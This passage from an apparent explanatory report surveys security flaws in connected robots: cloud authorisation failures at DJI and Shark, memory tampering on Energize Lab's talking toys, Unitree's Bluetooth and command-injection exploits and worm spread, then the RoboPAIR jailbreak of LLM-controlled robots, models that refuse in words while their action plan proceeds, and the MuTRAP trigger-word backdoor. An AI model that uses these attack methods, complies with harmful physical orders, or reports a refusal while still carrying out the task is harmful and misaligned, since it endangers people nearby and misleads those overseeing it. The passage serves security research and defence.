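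### DJI: one customer's token, thousands of vacuums

Early in 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to use a PlayStation controller to steer his DJI Romo, a robot vacuum with cameras and a microphone. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and he extracted the token that proved he owned it. Fortune (2026) reported that when his app connected, the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

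The cause was almost exactly the same as in Ana's example. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) explains that the vacuums exchange messages through a central server called a broker, which sorts the messages into channels. Each customer should have access only to their own machine's channel. DJI's broker checked that Azdoufal's token was valid but let him subscribe to all the other customers' channels too.

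Azdoufal could watch live video, listen through the microphones and see floor plans of strangers' homes. He could also work out each home's approximate location from its internet address. He could drive the vacuums because DJI's app offers remote driving. Sims, in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*, counts roughly 6,700 vacuums and several thousand portable power stations, which the same servers controlled.

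DJI and Azdoufal disagree over who deserves credit for the fix. DJI told Popular Science (*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*) that it had found the flaw itself in late January and fixed it with automatic updates on 8 and 10 February. Sims reports that DJI fixed the flaw shortly after Azdoufal alerted the company, and that DJI said the fix had not yet reached every system when he gained access. According to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026), DJI promised him $30,000.

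DJI also said that very few users had exploited the flaw and that nearly all of them were security researchers, which leaves some unaccounted for. Azdoufal later found more weaknesses, one so serious that The Verge, the technology site that broke the story, withheld the details. DJI launched the next model, the Romo 2, in September 2026 (Campbell, *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*, 2026).

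Popular Science warns that AI coding tools let people with less technical knowledge exploit flaws like this one. Azdoufal's case is some evidence for that, since he only wanted to play with his vacuum and the assistant did much of the reverse engineering. But he works with AI for a living, and once he had a token, the server made the rest easy.

### Shark: a certificate that worked on other machines

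Each of SharkNinja's Shark vacuums stores a digital certificate that identifies it to the cloud. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that the certificate from one vacuum also gave permission to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon Web Services, which hosts the servers. An expert quoted in Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026) calls this a classic failure to distinguish authentication from authorisation.

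An attacker could do much more with a Shark vacuum than with a Kia or Subaru. Tom's Hardware reported that the commands ran with root access, so the attacker was not limited to the functions in Shark's app. tokay0 gained remote control of a second vacuum he had bought for the purpose, and access to its stored home map, Wi-Fi password and, on models with a camera, live video.

He also monitored a single region for a day and saw over 1.5 million different serial numbers. About 674,000 of the vacuums sent back a reply associated with the command feature, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). These figures are estimates of how many vacuums an attacker might have reached, and he is known to have taken over only his own.

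SharkNinja received the report on 1 March 2026 and acknowledged it that month. CyberInsider reports that the usual 90-day disclosure period passed without a fix and that tokay0 published his method on 13 July. He records the flaw as patched on 20 July, 141 days after his report. *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (Vacuum Wars, 2026) quotes SharkNinja as saying it had "completely addressed" the problem. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

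SharkNinja's fix followed publicity, as did the Jeep recall, which came within three days of the Wired article. SharkNinja may have already scheduled its fix for July, but the publicity probably helped. It also put owners at risk for a week, since they had no patch and could only take their vacuums offline. After more than four months of private reporting, tokay0 had a reasonable case for publishing, though he could have described the danger without releasing the technique.

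### Energize Lab: changing what a toy says to a child

Azdoufal next examined the Eilik and Eiliko, pocket-sized talking robots that the Chinese company Energize Lab markets as digital companions. Many of the users are children. The robot sends its owner's speech to remote servers, where a language model produces the answers, and plays them back in a synthetic voice. Some of the servers had no login check, according to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*. In Ana's example, this means those servers tested neither L nor P.

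TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), relaying The Verge's investigation, reports that Azdoufal could reach what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko robots and 13 million conversations. Cybernews, working from Azdoufal's written account, puts the number of conversations at 8.3 million. Energize Lab's software had analysed the conversations to build profiles of the users, more than 31,000 of them children. One profile noted that a 52-year-old woman had trouble trusting her family and felt isolated, details that a fraudster could exploit.

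A toy this small can do harm mainly through what it says. With the cooperation of a Verge reporter who had bought an Eiliko, Azdoufal remotely changed its memory and responses. The robot then told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident and that the Earth was flat. When the reporter objected that a teacher had said otherwise, it insisted that the teacher was wrong. Some of the language model's safeguards still worked, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive orders.

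Unlike in the other cases, where an attacker issued commands, the attacker here altered the memory that the model treated as true, and the model produced the harmful sentences itself. The missing check on the server allowed memory tampering that usually requires an attacker to get the AI to accept a false entry. Azdoufal said someone could have made the same changes to every robot in the fleet at once.

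The Verge tried for more than a month to reach Energize Lab but got no substantive answer, according to Origo's *13 millió beszélgetéshez férhettek hozzá* (2026). Azdoufal submitted the flaws for official registration. Cybernews advised owners to consider turning off cloud conversations until the company fixed the flaws. It also reported signs that hackers had already broken into a server that Energize Lab shared with two Pakistani organisations. These signs don't show that anyone else had tampered with the robots, but they make the lack of known misuse less reassuring.

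### Fast repairs and large fleets

| Maker | Machines within reach | Time to fix | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia | Most connected models since 2013 | 64 days from report | None, according to Kia |
| Subaru | Connected cars in the US, Canada and Japan | About 16 hours from report | None, according to the researchers |
| DJI | About 6,700 vacuums, and over 10,000 devices in all | About two weeks after DJI says it found the flaw, with further flaws left over | A few users, nearly all of them researchers, according to DJI |
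| SharkNinja | Possibly 674,000 or more vacuums in one region | 141 days from report | None known |
| Energize Lab | About 68,000 robots | Not fixed when the press reported it in October 2026 | None known on the robots, but signs of a server break-in |

A maker can repair a flaw in its own server for every customer at once. Subaru protected its cars in three countries within a day, without any action by owners. Unitree, a Chinese maker of walking robots, likewise added a missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026. Fiat Chrysler, by contrast, had to patch the cars themselves and needed two years to reach nearly all of them.

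A company can fix a flaw on its own servers quickly, but only if it acts. Subaru and SharkNinja both had a problem of this kind, yet SharkNinja took about 200 times as long as Subaru to fix it. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to DEF CON, keeps a database of published flaws in robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of the database's 255 robot-specific entries, about half, have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. The database also covers flaws inside the robots, and some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, but buyers cannot count on prompt repairs.

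Until the maker fixes the flaw, every machine is exposed at once, and the owner has little defence. Even a strong password doesn't help. The owner may not even find out, as researchers showed when they added themselves as users of Kia and Subaru cars unnoticed. Notifying owners whenever a new user joins their account would be easy, and would have made an unnoticed takeover much harder.

The claims of no misuse deserve some caution because an attacker's request looks much like a customer's or a dealer's, and only the maker has the logs that might tell them apart. Kia's assurance carries some weight because Kia could check, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

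Fixing a flaw also doesn't recover data an intruder has already copied. A Wi-Fi password stolen from a Shark vacuum in June would still have worked after the July patch, until the owner changed it. A record of a driver's movements over a year stays sensitive for much longer.

The ability to fix a whole fleet in an afternoon is useful, but on balance it doesn't justify giving a server unlimited power over the machines. Kia's and Subaru's servers had no brake command to relay, so drivers kept control of their brakes even when authorisation failed. Shark's servers could pass on root commands, so a single overly broad permission was enough to give full control of the machine. A short list of remote commands also limits what dishonest employees can do and what the maker can do deliberately, the latter being a concern with Yutong's buses in Norway.

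## Unitree walking robots, 2025–2026: takeover by Bluetooth and spread between robots

Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, China, makes robot dogs and humanoids. Between spring 2025 and August 2026, researchers repeatedly published security flaws in these robots. Most of the attacks required being near the robot, whereas attackers could command the Kias and the Shark vacuums from anywhere. But an attacker who got into a Unitree robot usually gained root access, and some researchers claimed that a hijacked robot could then hijack others by itself.

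Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. The number of flaws found therefore doesn't show that Unitree's robots are less secure than its rivals'. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Darknavy, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, also took control of a robot dog from a competitor, Deep Robotics, within an hour.

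### The Go1's undocumented tunnel

In the first case, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a tunnel in the Go1, an older robot dog. The tunnel was a standing connection through which someone with the right access key could reach the dog and the network around it. Unitree had not documented the tunnel, and owners had no way to agree to or refuse it, according to *CVE-2025-2894* by AHA! (Austin Hackers Anonymous), a group that publishes flaws and assigns CVE numbers to them.

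Anyone who found the tunnel's web interface could, without logging in, see the dogs' locations and watch live video from those online (Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025)). If the owner had kept the factory password, an attacker could also take full control of the dog. Unitree cancelled the access key two days after the report. It could act that fast because the key belonged to an online service, so owners didn't have to install anything.

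Makris later asked whether Unitree was introducing such weaknesses on purpose or through sloppy development, and told IEEE Spectrum that "both answers are equally bad." They may be equally bad for an owner, but carelessness explains the later flaws better. Unitree already runs the update servers for its robots, so it has little need for a Bluetooth flaw that would also let everyone else in. This argument doesn't settle the question for the Go1, because its hidden connection was what a manufacturer would use to get access.

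### UniPwn: three mistakes in the Wi-Fi setup

A Unitree robot has no keyboard, so its owner uses a phone to set up its Wi-Fi. The phone connects to the robot over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link, and identifies itself. It then sends the network's name and password so the robot can join.

On 20 September 2025, Makris, Finisterre and Konstantin Severov disclosed that almost anyone in Bluetooth range could use this procedure to take over the robot. The attack, which they called UniPwn, affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum wrote that, to its knowledge, this was the first major public attack on a commercial humanoid.

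Unitree had made three mistakes. The phone and the robot encrypted their messages, but every robot used the same key, so a person who extracted it once could communicate with all of them. The robot also accepted anyone who sent one fixed word encrypted with that key, so anyone who had the key could pass as the owner. Finally, the robot put the network name and password into an operating system command without checking them. An attacker could therefore include further commands in the password, and the robot would run them with root access.

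None of the three flaws would have been nearly as serious alone. If only the true owner could send the unchecked input, it would mostly let owners tamper with their own robots. A shared key without the unchecked input would have exposed Wi-Fi passwords and let a stranger move the robot to another network, but not run programs on it. The official severity scores rate each flaw separately and so understate the combination. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* lists four CVE numbers with scores from 4.7 to 8.2 out of 10, and the two lowest belong to the weak identity check that let attackers reach the others. AHA! concedes in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that its own score of 7.3 is somewhat misleading because it assumes an attacker has to log in first.

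One attack worked on both robot dogs and humanoids because the models share firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. According to GCVE (2025), a public register of security flaws, all of Unitree's firmware comes from a single codebase with two main branches.

### Four months of messages, then publication

The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!'s timeline, the company indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years. Unitree stopped answering that month, and Makris published the shared keys. The full disclosure followed in September, 129 days after the first message.

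Publishing put owners at some risk because they had no patch to install. The researchers also released working attack code, which spared attackers much of the effort. But the 129-day wait was well beyond the usual 90, and nobody can keep a flaw secret for years when the key is in an app that anyone can download. Owners could also take precautions once they knew. Mayoral-Vilches advised them to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network, though he added that an owner had to hack the robot to secure it properly. Makris had tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, and says they ignored him. On balance, Makris was probably right to publish, although releasing the keys in July, two months before the explanation, helped attackers more than owners.

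Unitree announced nine days after the disclosure that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future." On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that the latest updates did not remove the flaw. Unitree may have finished most of the fixes but not yet distributed them, but owners were still unprotected 146 days after the first report.

### Ten weaknesses in the Go2

In *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (December 2025), Huang, Li and colleagues examined the Go2 from end to end. They recorded its Bluetooth traffic, reverse-engineered the phone app, tampered with requests to the cloud and probed the robot's sockets. They found ten weaknesses, which they called the "ten sins."

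The first three are in the Wi-Fi setup: the shared key, the predictable greeting and the exposure of the Wi-Fi password to anyone who has the key. Huang and colleagues describe all ten as previously undocumented, but UniPwn had made the first two public in September.

An attacker on the right network could exploit two more flaws. The phone app accepted any certificate from any server, so an attacker who controlled a Wi-Fi hotspot could pose as Unitree's cloud and read or change the traffic. The robot also allowed remote login with a factory password that it never required the owner to change. The earlier Go1 had the same problem.

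Unitree's cloud registered a robot to the first account that claimed it, and the robot held no secret that could prove who physically had it. Someone nearby could therefore claim a new or freshly reset robot before the buyer did. A separate weakness let an attacker with access to the app's traffic cancel the true owner's registration. Together, these weaknesses would let an attacker retake a robot each time the owner recovered it.

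Another weakness was in the Unitree phone app, which passed on motion commands from any other app on the same phone. The tenth required a cable connection to a USB socket on the robot, which gave access to all its stored software without a password. Huang and colleagues copied the software out this way. They infer that an attacker could also write back a modified version, which would survive anything the owner did in the app.

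The remaining weakness was the only one in the robot's AI: its language model refused abusive requests in English but complied in Chinese.

The ten weaknesses differ greatly in how much they matter. An attacker needs a few minutes alone with the robot to exploit the USB weakness, but only needs access to the same Wi-Fi network to use the factory password. At a university, that network may be open to thousands of people. Huang and colleagues tested only one robot model, and they argue that other makers' robots have similar problems but don't demonstrate it.

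### February 2026: a patch, and a flaw nobody reported

Olivier Laflamme and a colleague who uses the name Ruikai bought a Go2 in October 2025 and found a way to get root access within two days of its arrival. The published UniPwn tool sped up their work by letting them log in to the robot and study its software. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws. In the first (CVE-2026-27509), the robot accepted programs over its internal messaging system without checking who had sent them, as the Jeep's head unit had. Unitree had already hidden those messaging channels in newer firmware for ordinary customers. The researchers then found another way to reach the same code (CVE-2026-27510). The Go2's app lets users assemble movements from ready-made blocks, and the robot accepted whatever the app had stored, even if someone had altered it.

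This time Unitree answered within a day. It reproduced both attacks in November, opened a security centre on its website on 19 November, and released patches on 24 February 2026, 118 days after the first email. Laflamme praised its staff and thought the company was trying to rebuild trust after UniPwn. But there was one serious lapse in confidentiality, which coordinated disclosure relies on to keep details from attackers. Within days of the researchers giving Unitree a private link to their technical report, someone outside the company had posted it publicly. The researchers had it taken down.

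In the same month, Makris published a flaw in the protection of Unitree's firmware updates. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) states that the group made no attempt to notify the company, "given past hostility." An attacker could obtain the key that protects the updates and alter an update that a robot would still trust. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers every product Unitree was selling at the time. An attacker would also need a way to deliver the altered update, and no method was publicly known.

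Makris had good reason to be bitter, but his decision is harder to defend than the one in September. When he first approached AHA! about this flaw on 30 December, Unitree's security centre had been open for six weeks and the company was working with Laflamme. He could have sent Unitree a report and set a deadline.

### UniBLEed and the question of fixed firmware

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1, a humanoid that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) and costs around $20,000. On 27 August 2026 he published two more ways to gain root access. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his account at length.

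He called the Bluetooth route UniBLEed (CVE-2026-76640). The G1 he tested had its own key, which suggests that Unitree had replaced the shared key after UniPwn. The robot would send this key to any nearby device, but encrypted so that only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. This design was reasonable, but the cloud decrypted the key for anyone with a free Unitree account without checking that the robot belonged to that account, the same check that was missing in the example of Ana and Ben.

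An attacker with the key could reach the Wi-Fi setup, which almost a year after UniPwn still did not treat a user's text purely as data. Another bug, a memory overflow like the one in the Chevrolet Impala's modem, then gave the attacker root access.

The other route (CVE-2026-76639) needed access to the robot's network instead of Bluetooth. The G1 has a chatbot that accepts files of background knowledge, and it didn't properly check where it stored them. An attacker could use this to make the robot run a program with root access. The flaw was in the AI feature's ordinary file handling, so the attack didn't depend on how the model responded. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10.

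Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, about two months after the report, and paid Laflamme $5,000. He described the cooperation as close to ideal.

Reports differ on what this left unprotected. Some headlines and summaries describe an attack on any G1 within Bluetooth range, which was no longer accurate when they appeared. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports more precisely that the July check stopped strangers from getting the key to someone else's robot, but that owners could still get the key to their own, and that no accessible guidance from Unitree identified a firmware version that fixed either flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching, with firmware "through 1.5.2" as affected. That was probably the newest version known to be affected, so the listing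 doesn't show that later versions are safe.

As of 28 August 2026, Unitree was confirmed to have blocked the worst use of the Bluetooth flaw at its servers, but owners had no confirmed fix to install for either flaw. Someone who obtained a robot's key before July may still be able to use it, unless Unitree has since changed the keys.

| Flaw | Robots | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented tunnel | Go1 | Access key cancelled two days after the report |
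| UniPwn | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Not fixed by updates up to 7 October 2025 |
| Programs accepted from the network | Go2 | Patched in February 2026, but probably not on the EDU version |
| Altered movement blocks | Go2 | Patched in February 2026 |
| Firmware update key | All models on sale in February 2026 | Unitree not notified before publication |
| UniBLEed | G1 EDU | Strangers blocked by the cloud since July 2026, no confirmed firmware fix |
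| Chatbot file handling | G1 EDU | No confirmed firmware fix |

Darknavy's researchers found that the G1's radio remote control used no encryption and only a very weak check of the sender, and they took over a G1 they had never touched. Unitree told them it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware, according to heise's *39C3*, a report on their talk at a hacker congress in Hamburg in December 2025.

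The EDU versions are the most exposed because their buyers want to program the robots themselves. Unitree told Laflamme that it would probably leave the first Go2 flaw open on them for this reason. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer interviewed by Qiao, says Unitree often ships robots with remote login and low-level control switched on to make debugging easier, while carmakers normally turn such functions off before a sale. A laboratory may well need this access, but it then has to protect the robots with its own network.

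### Can one robot infect the next?

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, like the one Miller and Valasek declined to build for the Jeep. Makris and his colleagues warned that an infected Unitree robot could automatically scan for others in Bluetooth range and take them over, until the attacker controlled a network of them.

The claim that UniPwn can spread from robot to robot is a deduction. Once an attacker has root access to a robot with a Bluetooth radio, the robot can run any program, including the one that attacked it, and nearby robots all accept the same key. The reasoning is sound, but the accounts of UniPwn describe no test in which one robot infected another. The GCVE record of the main flaw also includes an assessment of "Automatable: no" from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, probably because an attacker must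 be within radio range.

Laflamme went further with UniBLEed and tested the attack between two G1s in the same room. The published accounts don't give the distance between them. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeats the claim that the attack can then pass to the next G1 "and so on indefinitely," but a test with two robots can show only one jump. Paganini is more careful and says it is unclear how far a chain reaction could spread.

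At GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai, contestants in 2025 hijacked an internet-connected robot by speaking to it and used it to take over a second robot that was offline, all in under three minutes, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). One of the robots then punched a mannequin to the ground. The article says the robots were linked by NFC, the technology of contactless payment cards, which works over a few centimetres. This could be a mistranslation of a more general term for short-range radio, in which case such an attack might reach much farther. The test again involved only two robots, but it showed that keeping a robot off the internet is not enough to protect it.

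Whether two robots become two hundred depends on how many new infections each infected robot causes. As a rough model,

R = k × v × s

where k is the number of other robots that come within range before someone notices, v is the share of them that are still vulnerable, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. An outbreak grows only while R is above 1. Suppose a laboratory keeps ten G1s on one floor, all of them vulnerable, and half of all attempts succeed. The first infected robot then has nine neighbours and R = 9 × 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, so most of the laboratory could soon be under the attacker's control. For a family with one robot dog, k is close to zero and the outbreak ends there.

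Even in the laboratory, R falls as the attack runs out of new robots. The attack could reach another building only if an infected robot went there, for example to a trade fair, a repair shop or a rental company's next customer. AHA! suggests that an attacker could walk a hijacked robot towards others, which would extend the attack's range until the battery ran out or a door blocked the way. Darknavy's researchers said in Hamburg that Unitree had sold over 50,000 G1s, but a worm's spread depends on how close together the robots are, which is hard to judge from a worldwide total.

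UniBLEed needed Unitree's cloud to open a new key each time it spread to another robot, so the company could have stopped an outbreak centrally. Since July, Unitree's servers should refuse these requests, but robots registered to one account might still be exposed if an attacker stole that account's login. UniPwn needed no server and worked on several models, so it would have been a more effective worm, and only new firmware on each robot could stop it.

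A worm therefore seems unlikely to spread between robots across a city at present, and there is no known case of one robot infecting another outside a test. An outbreak is more likely inside one laboratory, warehouse or rental fleet, where many identical robots stand close together and often run the EDU software that Unitree patches least. A nearby attacker with a laptop could do much the same damage there without a worm.

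### What root access gives an attacker

On the G1, the Bluetooth attack gives root access to the computer that makes the robot walk, which The Hacker News calls the Locomotion PC. An attacker with this access can command the motors and switch off their safeguards. Laflamme says he could have disabled functions including collision detection, and notes that a robot this heavy could badly hurt a child it ran into.

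Darknavy demonstrated something similar on a Unitree humanoid in front of Qiao, the reporter. After about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at Qiao, swinging its fist. The researchers said they first took control remotely and then bypassed the official controller to drive the motors directly. In separate work on the cheaper G1 Air, they altered the control software to unlock movements that Unitree had disabled, and trained the robot to box a dummy when it heard a codeword.

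Root access also lets an attacker use the robot's sensors. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a summary of Unitree's own materials by the Czech research institute CIIRC, lists a depth camera, a laser scanner and four microphones on the G1. An attacker could watch and listen in a laboratory or a police station for months without moving the robot. Makris warns that a malicious program could hide in the startup routine, send out data and block new firmware, so a patch might come too late.

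Any AI model on board is just another set of files to such an attacker, who can read it, replace it or add a backdoor to it. But the attacker doesn't need to touch the model to make the robot do something it would refuse. In the earlier planning formula, p = G(u, o), G is the model and p is the plan. Other software, C, then turns the plan into motor commands:

m = C(G(u, o))

A refusal happens inside G, when the model receives a harmful instruction and declines to plan for it. An attacker with root access can write m directly, so the model never receives a request it could refuse. The attacker can also use the model by feeding it a false picture of the room, so that it plans a harmful movement as if the way were clear.

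Huang and colleagues conclude from the ten weaknesses they describe that "even a perfectly aligned AI model cannot compensate for fragile cryptography." That is true once an attacker has root access, but the model can matter a great deal before then. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao report that a single spoken or typed sentence got the G1's language model to run system commands with root access. A model that refused would have closed that route. A robot maker could also close it by never giving the model's software root access.

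Protection against an intruder with root access has to come from parts that the main computer cannot override. Huang and colleagues recommend separating the control of dangerous movements from user-facing software and building a firmware check into the robot's hardware. A separate motor controller could limit force and speed regardless of the main computer's commands. The operator also needs a way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on its software. The humanoid that Darknavy hijacked did not respond to its handheld controller, so a stop command from that controller would presumably have failed, but a switch that physically cuts power to the motors would still have worked.

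## Robots that take orders from a language model: jailbreaks and hidden triggers

An attacker with root access can bypass a robot's AI model and drive the motors directly. Other attackers leave the robot's computer alone and either jailbreak the model with an order or plant a backdoor in it before the robot reaches its owner. Researchers have demonstrated both jailbreaks and backdoors on real robots and have built defences that check a plan before the robot carries it out.

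### RoboPAIR: an automated search for a jailbreak

In October 2024, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues published *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, which introduced RoboPAIR. They call it the first algorithm for jailbreaking robots controlled by language models. RoboPAIR is based on PAIR, a program that jailbreaks chatbots.

PAIR adapts its jailbreak prompt to the target model, whereas a hand-written jailbreak uses fixed text. One language model writes a prompt, the target generates a response, and a second model scores the response from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak). The first model then receives the score and writes a new prompt.

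PAIR did badly on robots. It often got the target model to write a story or a tutorial about the harmful act, which counts as a success against a chatbot but doesn't move a robot. When the target did write code, the code often called functions that the robot didn't have. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes the core challenge of such attacks as getting the model to produce commands that the robot can run.

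RoboPAIR therefore gives the attacking model a list of the robot's functions and adds a syntax checker, another language model that scores whether the robot could run the answer. The search ends when both scores reach 10. If that doesn't happen within ten rounds, the researchers use the best attempt. Two human experts also checked the results.

The researchers attacked three systems, with a different level of access to each:

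- **Dolphins** is a driving model from NVIDIA that takes a short video and a question and answers in text. It is open source, so the attacker could see everything, including the model's internal parameters.
- **The Jackal** is a small wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, which the researchers ran with GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker knew the system's design and the planner's standing instructions, but could not change the software that controlled the wheels and sensors.
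- **The Go2**, Unitree's robot dog, used GPT-3.5 and accepted only voice commands. The researchers got the model to reveal its standing instructions and ran the search on a copy of the set-up. They then read the resulting orders aloud into Unitree's phone app.

The tests covered seven harmful tasks per system, with five trials per task. The tasks for Dolphins included planning to hit pedestrians and planning to drive off a bridge. Those for the two robots included blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching people and colliding with a person.

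| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Second request with less detail, after a refusal | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Fixed, hand-written template | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| PAIR | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

RoboPAIR's perfect score is the success rate of searches of up to ten rounds, not of single orders. The sample is also small. A method with a true success rate of 92 per cent would succeed in all 35 trials about one time in twenty. Success also meant different things on different systems. Dolphins only had to describe a dangerous manoeuvre, without moving a car. The Go2 physically carried out its tasks, but for "delivering a bomb" it only had to walk forward one metre and sit down.

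The second row of the table is more worrying than the last because the method takes no skill or software. After a refusal, the researchers asked for the movements again but left out most of the circumstances, and the Go2 obeyed 34 times out of 35. Robey and colleagues ask whether automated attacks like theirs are necessary, and conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs."

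Their explanation is that harm depends on context far more for a robot than for a chatbot. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful wherever someone types it, but an order to walk forward is harmful only if somebody is in the way, which you can't tell from the words alone.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones have been tested too little. In the most careful comparison, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues gave a simulated robot 300 dangerous household orders, covering risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. They report largely consistent results with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 as planners.

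With GPT-4o and no added protection, RoboPAIR caused the intended harm in 49.7 per cent of cases. The five attacks tested averaged 47.7 per cent.

The new test was harder for the attacker, so its result doesn't mean that robots became twice as safe after 2024. The model was the same GPT-4o that failed every RoboPAIR trial on the Jackal. In the new test, the harm had to actually happen in the simulated home, and the robot completed only 64.8 per cent of even harmless tasks. Some of the attacks probably failed because the robot couldn't carry out instructions it hadn't refused. A more capable model might refuse more often, but it would also be better at causing the harm when it complied.

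Another study from 2026, *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, reports success rates above 80 per cent on several simulated systems. Its real-world tests used safe objects in place of dangerous ones.

Jailbreaks also work on vision-language-action models. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), researchers used text attacks to make common models produce any movement in their range, and the effect often lasted well beyond the first movement.

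### Refusing in words and acting anyway

When a chatbot writes "I can't help with that", it has refused, because its text is all it produces. A robot's model often produces two things: a sentence for the user and a list of actions for the control software. The earlier planning formula can be extended to show this:

(w, p) = G(u, o)

m = C(p)

The symbols are the same as before, except that the model G now returns words w for the user as well as the plan p. The control software C uses only the plan, so the robot still moves if the model returns an apology along with a filled-in plan.

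*BadRobot* (2024) calls this "safety misalignment" and lists it as one of three attack types. The other two are jailbreaks that corrupt both the robot's words and its actions, and requests that disguise a harmful act in innocent language. The paper includes 277 harmful requests suited to robots, covering harms from physical injury to fraud.

The gap probably comes from training. Companies teach refusal mainly through conversations, as Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, while a plan looks more like computer code. Robot makers also instruct the model to answer in a fixed format with a place for actions, and nothing forces those actions to agree with the rest of the answer. In a mild example from the RoboPAIR experiments, the Go2's answer described the task as just a film scene while the robot carried it out.

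In the simulated home, an attack aimed at the gap between what the model says and what it plans caused harm in 48.1 per cent of cases. The figure doesn't show how often the model also refused in words, so the gap's share of the harm is unknown. A safety test should still check the plan, because a tester who counts only verbal refusals could declare a robot safe while it carries on with the task.

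A robot maker could have the control software discard any plan that comes with a refusal. *BadRobot* proposes a broader check that compares the planned actions with the model's words and treats a mismatch as a warning. This check would catch a robot that refuses in words and acts anyway, but not one whose model has been misled by a false story and openly describes its harmful plan.

### Does an attacker who can speak to the robot gain anything?

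Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access, which they give as one reason publishing was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A sceptic could go further and say that such jailbreaks hardly matter, because someone standing next to a robot dog could use its remote control, and someone who wants to knock a shelf onto a colleague can push the shelf over by hand.

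This is mostly right for a privately owned Go2. Its harmful tasks consisted of walking, sitting and taking pictures, which an owner can order anyway, so the owner gains little by tricking the model into doing them.

The objection is much weaker when some of the people who can speak to a robot aren't entitled to direct it. Suppose a hotel has a delivery robot that takes spoken requests. A guest may ask it for towels, but may not send it into another guest's room. If the hotel relies on the model to enforce that rule, a guest who jailbreaks it gains the operator's powers. The robot might also pass through doors that the guest can't open, or film people who have stopped noticing it.

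An attacker who has taken over the owner's account could also send orders from another country, if the maker's app accepts them. The model's software may also have more access than any user should. On the Unitree G1, for example, one sentence was enough to run system commands with root access.

An attacker therefore gains only the ability to do things with the robot that they couldn't already do. This is almost nothing for a toy in its owner's living room, but it could be considerable for a strong robot in a public building. The building's owner shouldn't rely on the model's refusals to prevent misuse.

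### MuTRAP: a trigger word planted before delivery

At IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, a group from Binghamton University in New York presented a backdoor attack on robot planners, called MuTRAP.

The attack exploits the way some companies adapt a general language model to a robot. The large model runs unchanged on a central server, and a specialist trains a small add-on for a particular job, such as kitchen work. This add-on, called a soft prompt, is a block of numbers that goes in with every request and steers the model towards good plans for that job. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker trains the soft prompt or supplies its training examples, without tampering with the robot or the large model.

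In slightly simplified form, the robot gets its plan from

y = F(P, x)

where F is the large model, P the add-on, x the task and y the plan. The attacker trains P on two kinds of example at once. Ordinary tasks lead to ordinary plans, while tasks with a trigger word t added lead to a harmful plan:

y′ = F(P, x + t)

The training rewards the add-on for getting both right.

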